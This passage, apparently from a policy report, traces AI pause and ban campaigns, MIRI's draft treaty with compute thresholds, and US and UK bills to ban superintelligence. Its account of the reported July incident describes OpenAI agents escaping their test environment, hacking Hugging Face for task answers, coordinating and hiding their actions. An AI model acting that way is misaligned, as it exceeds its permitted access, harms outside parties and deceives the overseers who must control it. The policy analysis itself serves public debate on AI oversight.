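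In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers they might have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible. The script worked best when it began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, and raised the threat to humanity last.

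The story probably helped, but Engagious changed other things at the same time. In the second script, it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Focus groups are also too small to give reliable percentages. The finding about Musk, Altman and Amodei raises a doubt about relying on famous names, though FLI had recruited conservatives such as Steve Bannon for its statement, and Engagious doesn't report testing them.

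The policies in the script were government testing, incident reports, an emergency "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, state safety laws and more local say over data centres. In the first round, participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation". Engagious does not report testing a pause or a ban, and its sessions took place too late to have influenced what FLI did in 2025.

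### Did anyone test "pause" against "ban"?

No campaign appears to have published a test from before October 2025 that compared "pause" with "ban" or with a ban on superintelligence. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, from April 2023, is the nearest thing to an early message test of a halt. It describes six surveys of 50 Americans each, which measured opinions before and after people saw a news item, such as Stuart Russell explaining on CNN why AI experiments must stop. The surveys asked about support for a moratorium and compared media items rather than different demands. Because the samples were so small, the margin of error on any percentage was up to 14 points.

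AIPI is unusually open about using polls as a political tool. In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (September 2023), it said its mission was to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It thought politicians had an incentive to slow AI down because most voters wanted that. This is good evidence that advocates used polls to win lawmakers over to restraint, but polls would explain the move to a ban only if advocates also used them to decide what to ask for.

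The limited public discussion of the words "pause" and "ban" concerned their meaning. A remark published with *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* favours Lucius Bushnaq's phrase "some form of global ban or pause", because its ambiguity makes clear that a pause could be indefinite and a ban temporary. Tegmark, in a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, divided people who worry about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. A demand that names superintelligence makes people choose between those camps, while a general warning about extinction does not. Forcing that choice is a plausible motive for the 2025 wording, unrelated to polls, but the connection between the post and the wording is an inference.

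The dates also make it less likely that FLI's poll shaped the statement. Bryson Gillette began interviewing on 29 September, a week after the date FLI's own list gives for the statement. If FLI had settled the text by that earlier date, the text predates the poll. FLI also wrote that it knew of no earlier large public survey dealing specifically with attitudes to AGI and superintelligence, so it was probably not relying on someone else's. FLI or another group could still have had private results. Campaigns often keep such research to themselves, so its absence from the record is only weak evidence that nobody did any.

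Public opinion did influence at least one campaign. MIRI turned to politics partly because people had taken the warnings of 2023 more seriously than it expected. It was responding to that general reaction, not to a comparison of demands. PauseAI kept the word "pause" throughout. If private research had shown a clear advantage for "ban", and the groups had shared it, more of them would probably have adopted that word.

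FLI could have made the comparison in its 2025 poll at little extra cost by asking a random half of its 2,000 respondents about a pause on superintelligence and the other half about a ban, with the same condition for lifting each. This design would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, the size of the gap between the pause and the ban in the AIMS survey.

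## Turning the demand into treaties and bills

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence need a rule that officials can apply and courts can enforce, whereas pollsters can ask about it without explaining how anyone would recognise it. Such a rule is unusually hard to write because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. If the authorities wait until a system is finished to test it, the company will already have built what the law forbids, and the system may be able to resist a court order.

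Drafters have therefore turned to precursors of superintelligence that inspectors can look for now, such as very large training runs or models that deceive their testers. Nuclear inspectors similarly track enriched uranium instead of waiting for a bomb. But physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence needs. A low limit would ban a good deal of harmless AI, but a high one may take effect too late.

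### A treaty limit far below the frontier

Scher and colleagues at MIRI use their draft treaty to describe what the prohibition in FLI's 2025 statement could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty sets low compute thresholds, 10²⁴ FLOP for a ban and 10²² FLOP for approval and monitoring, which could change during negotiations or afterwards.

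Scher and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be this low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting them too high could be disastrous. They also want to stop before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research, since such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Their treaty would therefore halt progress well before the point named in FLI's sentence.

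The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the treaty's limit. Newer models may have taken more, so this is a conservative estimate for a current frontier run. If a run of this size lasted 100 days at a steady speed, the developer would need permission to continue after about three minutes and would break the treaty after about five hours. The table also shows a looser limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the sponsors of an American bill chose in September 2026.

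| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the treaty's 10²⁴ | Compared with the bill's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | under half |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times | half |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | twice |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | 50 times |

The treaty would stop the frontier from advancing, but existing models would stay in use, and new models under the limit could still be quite good. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since GPT-4's release, they are now about 60 times as efficient. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then do what would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, which is three times the compute used to train GPT-4.

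If the same improvement continued, it would make the treaty ineffective. At a threefold yearly rate, a legal training run could match Grok 4 in under six years. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Methods other than deep learning might need far less compute and so stay below the thresholds.

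### Watching chips and researchers

To enforce the compute limits, the coalition would have to find existing AI chips. Governments would use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, even though this would be easier and new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

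The proposed limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites fits the thresholds fairly well. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses half of that, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden group of chips could therefore train a small unapproved model but not a large one. Many hidden groups would be more dangerous, so the coalition would have to search for them.

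Research is harder to inspect than chips because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues think the task is somewhat easier because few people could contribute to the research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors of medium-sized training runs would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. The treaty would protect narrow applications such as self-driving cars. But a better way to train a car's network may also be a better way to train a language model, so somebody would have to decide whether research on it was forbidden.

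Scher and colleagues wrote that if AI able to automate much of AI development already existed, a treaty would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more invasive. Laboratories now give AI a growing share of their research. A treaty signed in December 2026 might therefore need the controls on use that their draft treaty was designed to avoid.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems, and there would have to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

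The suggested conditions spell out the scientific half of FLI's demand but omit the other half, public buy-in, and leave the decision to world leaders. Those leaders might also abandon the treaty before any of the conditions were met if they came to fear that a secret project would build superintelligence first.

Dean Ball predicted that enforcing a ban would require a global body with dangerous powers, and the draft's inspections, interviews and research controls give his prediction some support. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the system, but answer that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. That is a good reason to prefer the treaty to an unregulated race, though it doesn't reduce the inspectors' power.

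### A moratorium on buildings

American legislators began with data centers, which are easier to inspect. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. Its findings, which set out the reasons for the bill, quote both of FLI's demands, the six-month pause and the prohibition on superintelligence. The quotation from the 2023 letter includes the six-month pause, but an ellipsis replaces FLI's principle that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence in their effects.

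The bill's rule would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, the sites that house the chips, but it contains neither demand and would not forbid any kind of training. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector can check power capacity and cooling with a floor plan and an electricity meter, but could not check for superintelligence that way.

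But a company could carry on training models with the chips it already had. The bill resembles the case in the overhang calculations where hardware stops growing but algorithms keep improving, except that it would apply only in the United States. Sanders tried to limit the advantage this would give other countries by including a ban on exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The ban would probably cover almost every country at first, since the United States had not yet passed such laws either.

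The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The laws would have to:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release
- prevent job losses due to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
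- let affected communities reject a data centre, and require union jobs in those that went ahead

This is a conditional pause, and Congress decides whether the conditions have been met. It does not require a scientific consensus about superintelligence or a measure of public consent. The conditions do not bind Congress, which could repeal the law and end the moratorium without meeting any of them. They matter more as pressure, because companies that want to build would have a reason to support the laws that let them start again.

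Meeting the whole list would still be very difficult. Building a data centre that does nothing to worsen climate change would be hard by itself. Stephen Clare's comparison of such conditions to the requests that block new housing applies almost literally here.

### The Hugging Face incident

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders's office presented the bill as a response to recent events, above all an incident at OpenAI that became public in July.

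According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers that would help them complete an assignment. They coordinated with one another, acknowledged that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders's office said that OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The office also cited admissions by Anthropic and Meta that their systems had hacked into other companies, and the use of AI to create new viruses.

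The incident probably explains the bill's timing better than its content. Sanders had proposed the data-centre moratorium four months before the incident became public. The agents weren't superintelligent, and they were trying to finish a task, not to take over anything. The incident is strong evidence that a leading laboratory could lose control of the systems it had, which supports rules on containment at least as directly as a ban on much more powerful systems. The sponsors argued that companies that can't contain today's AI should not build anything stronger.

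### A permanent ban joined to a temporary pause

The bill's two main parts are a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI systems. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

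The bill's threshold for the pause is half the estimate for GPT-4, so its scope is almost the same as that of the 2023 letter. By 2026 that scope covered much more of the industry, because dozens of models had passed the threshold. The charter resembles the licence that FLI requested when the six months in its letter ran out. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill therefore combines FLI's three successive demands, for a pause, a licence and a prohibition.

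FLI's 2025 statement would allow the prohibition to be lifted if scientists and the public eventually agreed. The bill drops those conditions and makes its ban permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it. Only the bill's pause has a condition, which concerns an institution rather than a discovery. Scott Alexander had called this kind of pause a "regulatory pause" in 2023.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the government of the day. A president who disliked AI could prolong it for years by leaving some of the department's posts empty, since few agencies are ever fully staffed, while one who liked AI could fill the posts in a few months and approve weak rules. The length of the pause would not reflect how well anyone understood the technology in either case.

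In their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. With penalties like these, the bill has to define what it bans clearly enough for researchers to tell in advance which projects are illegal.

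### "Match or exceed"

The sponsors' definition changed between the announcement and the introduction of the bill.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
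| The bill, 23 September 2026, as Stan reports it | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks |

Both versions of the bill also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The September summary is much broader than FLI's statement. "Match" replaces "significantly outperform", "a broad range" replaces "essentially all", and the comparison is with human performance in general, not with all humans. Suppose a model is tested on 100 kinds of mental work. It at least matches a typical professional at 70 of them, beats a typical professional at 55, and beats every living person at 15. The model would probably be illegal under the summary, since 70 kinds is a broad range. It would also be illegal under the version of 23 September if human performance means a typical professional's, because 55 is a majority. It would fall far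 short of superintelligence under FLI's definition, because it beats every living person at only 15 kinds of work.

AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks is usually called AGI, not superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day of the announcement. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's definition would have covered a product that had just gone on sale.

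Changing "match or exceed" to "beats" excludes systems that only match people, but it leaves open which people the law means. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the test more simply, as whether a system exceeds human cognitive ability. A court would have to choose between the average adult, a trained expert and the best person alive, and AI could reach those levels years apart. It would also need a list of domains. A model may beat most people at most school subjects but fail at running a small shop, so whether it beats people in more than half of the domains depends on how finely the list divides schoolwork and shopkeeping.

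According to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to legislation, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, includes in its definition of superintelligence both superhuman cognitive performance and the ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The bill's threshold for an advanced system is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Including autonomy is useful because a system that only answers questions is less likely to escape human control. But companies already sell agents that work alone for days, so the autonomy criterion excludes fewer systems than it once would have.

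### Would the ban cover today's AI?

The bill's critics say it would criminalize AI already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) charges that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits they want to ban. The bill calls these traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

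The sponsors' case for the bill helps its critics. Sanders's office described agents that had broken their restrictions, and its examples of dangerous AI came from existing products and experiments. Using those examples to justify the law makes it harder to claim that it would affect only future systems. Deception is an especially broad category, since it includes a poker program's bluffs, and no one thinks such a program is on the way to superintelligence.

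The seriousness of the charge depends on what would happen to a system with one of these traits. Roll Call describes a ban on AI that displays them, which might force a company to withdraw a model that misled its testers once. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which would lead the department to investigate. The sponsors' summary suggests a position in between, with the department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligence. A developer could then repair a model and keep it, if there were a reliable way to remove the trait.

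Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was hopeful about medical breakthroughs. It would not pause most software, or narrow scientific tools below the threshold. But the leading general chatbots are well above 10²⁵ operations, and their makers would need charters to keep selling them. The critics are therefore right that the bill would affect existing products, though the word "criminalize" fits only the strictest reading of the rule on precursors.

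Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had complained in 2023 that the pause letter produced too little action, thought that a permanent ban by one country went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people had better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wanted an AI agency. His position is closer to FLI's statement than the bill is, because he would let the halt end when knowledge improves.

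The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide. Neither the domestic ban nor the pause would depend on those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause without them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Most of the voters AIPI polled in June similarly preferred safety standards to a ban.

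### Britain defines superintelligence by the damage it could do

ControlAI avoided the comparison with human intelligence. It drafted a British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. *ControlAI's UK ASI Draft Bill* describes three purposes: to prohibit superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to have Britain start leading talks towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in Parliament shortly before the American bill.

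*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's central definition, which covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. Developing such a system would be a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment.

This definition is closer to what campaigners fear than a test of cognitive ability is. A machine that surpassed every human at essays and algebra but could not act would endanger nobody. The definition also spares judges from having to define human performance. But they would have to decide what a system could do to the police, the armed forces or the government, and nobody can safely find that out by letting it try. Testers can look for component skills, such as breaking into computers or persuading officials,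 but they would then be judging precursors again.

The definition may also cover systems that aren't superintelligent. A specialised hacking program that disabled the emergency services might subvert human authorities effectively while being useless at everything else. Sobel might be willing to ban that too, but "superintelligence" would then mean something different in British law from what it means in FLI's statement.

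Sobel and ControlAI had used another definition in an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. *ControlAI's UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" suggests that a system would need all three abilities. OpenAI's agents arguably escaped human oversight in July but did not upend international stability.

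Unlike a pause or a ban, a power to shut down data centres would let companies build whatever they liked until a minister intervened, and the minister would have to intervene in time. In a PoliticsHome article that cited the July hack, Sobel admitted that the power had limits and that it left open what to do about systems more capable than the people guarding them. The power is easier to write into law than a pause or a ban because it requires evidence of an emergency rather than a forecast of one. That is also its weakness, because the argument for banning superintelligence is that by the time an emergency is evident, it may be too late to stop.

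### Dates and speed limits return

Proposals with end dates continued after the turn to prohibition. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, a delay of more than 13 years and about 27 times as long as the pause FLI first called for.

A year in such a proposal can be either a deadline or an estimate. If a treaty expired in 2040, Scott Aaronson's old questions would apply again, because the date alone would not make it safe to proceed. If 2040 is an estimate of how long the safety work will take, as ControlAI's 20 years was an estimate of how long its measures could hold, the halt still needs a condition for lifting it. Governments would mainly use the year to judge how long their institutions must last.

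If algorithms improved threefold a year for 13 years, the same computing power would achieve about 1.6 million times as much by the end. Even a small fraction of that gain would make a fixed limit on computing power obsolete, so a long delay needs a limit that falls over time or research controls like those in MIRI's treaty.

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a slower pace in AI development, backed by legislation, instead of a halt. The findings of Sanders's March bill had already quoted him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI down if other countries did the same. They also reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause on similar terms.

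Under a speed limit, unlike a pause, development never stops. Suppose a laboratory would normally release a much stronger model every six months, and a law makes it wait a year. A system six models away then arrives in six years instead of three, which gives researchers and governments three more years. There is no sudden restart, so a slowdown largely avoids the overhang problem if it also limits the size of each step. Companies may also find a slowdown easier to accept than a pause.

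Critics replied within days that Amodei's proposal falls short, and it does fall short of FLI's 2025 demand. A slowdown delays superintelligence without requiring anyone to show that it is safe, or that the public wants it, before a company builds it. Unlike the normal pace, the slowdown in the example would give researchers enough time to solve alignment if they needed five years. But if they needed thirty, as Eliezer Yudkowsky thought quite possible, the laboratory would still reach its sixth model on schedule. A legislature could prevent that by making each step depend on evidence of safety, but that would turn the speed limit into a series of conditional pauses.

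Amodei's delay of Anthropic's next model, which he may extend in January, already looks a little like one. Unlike FLI's six-month pause, it has a named person who decides whether to go ahead, but that person is Amodei, who runs the company that wants to release the model.
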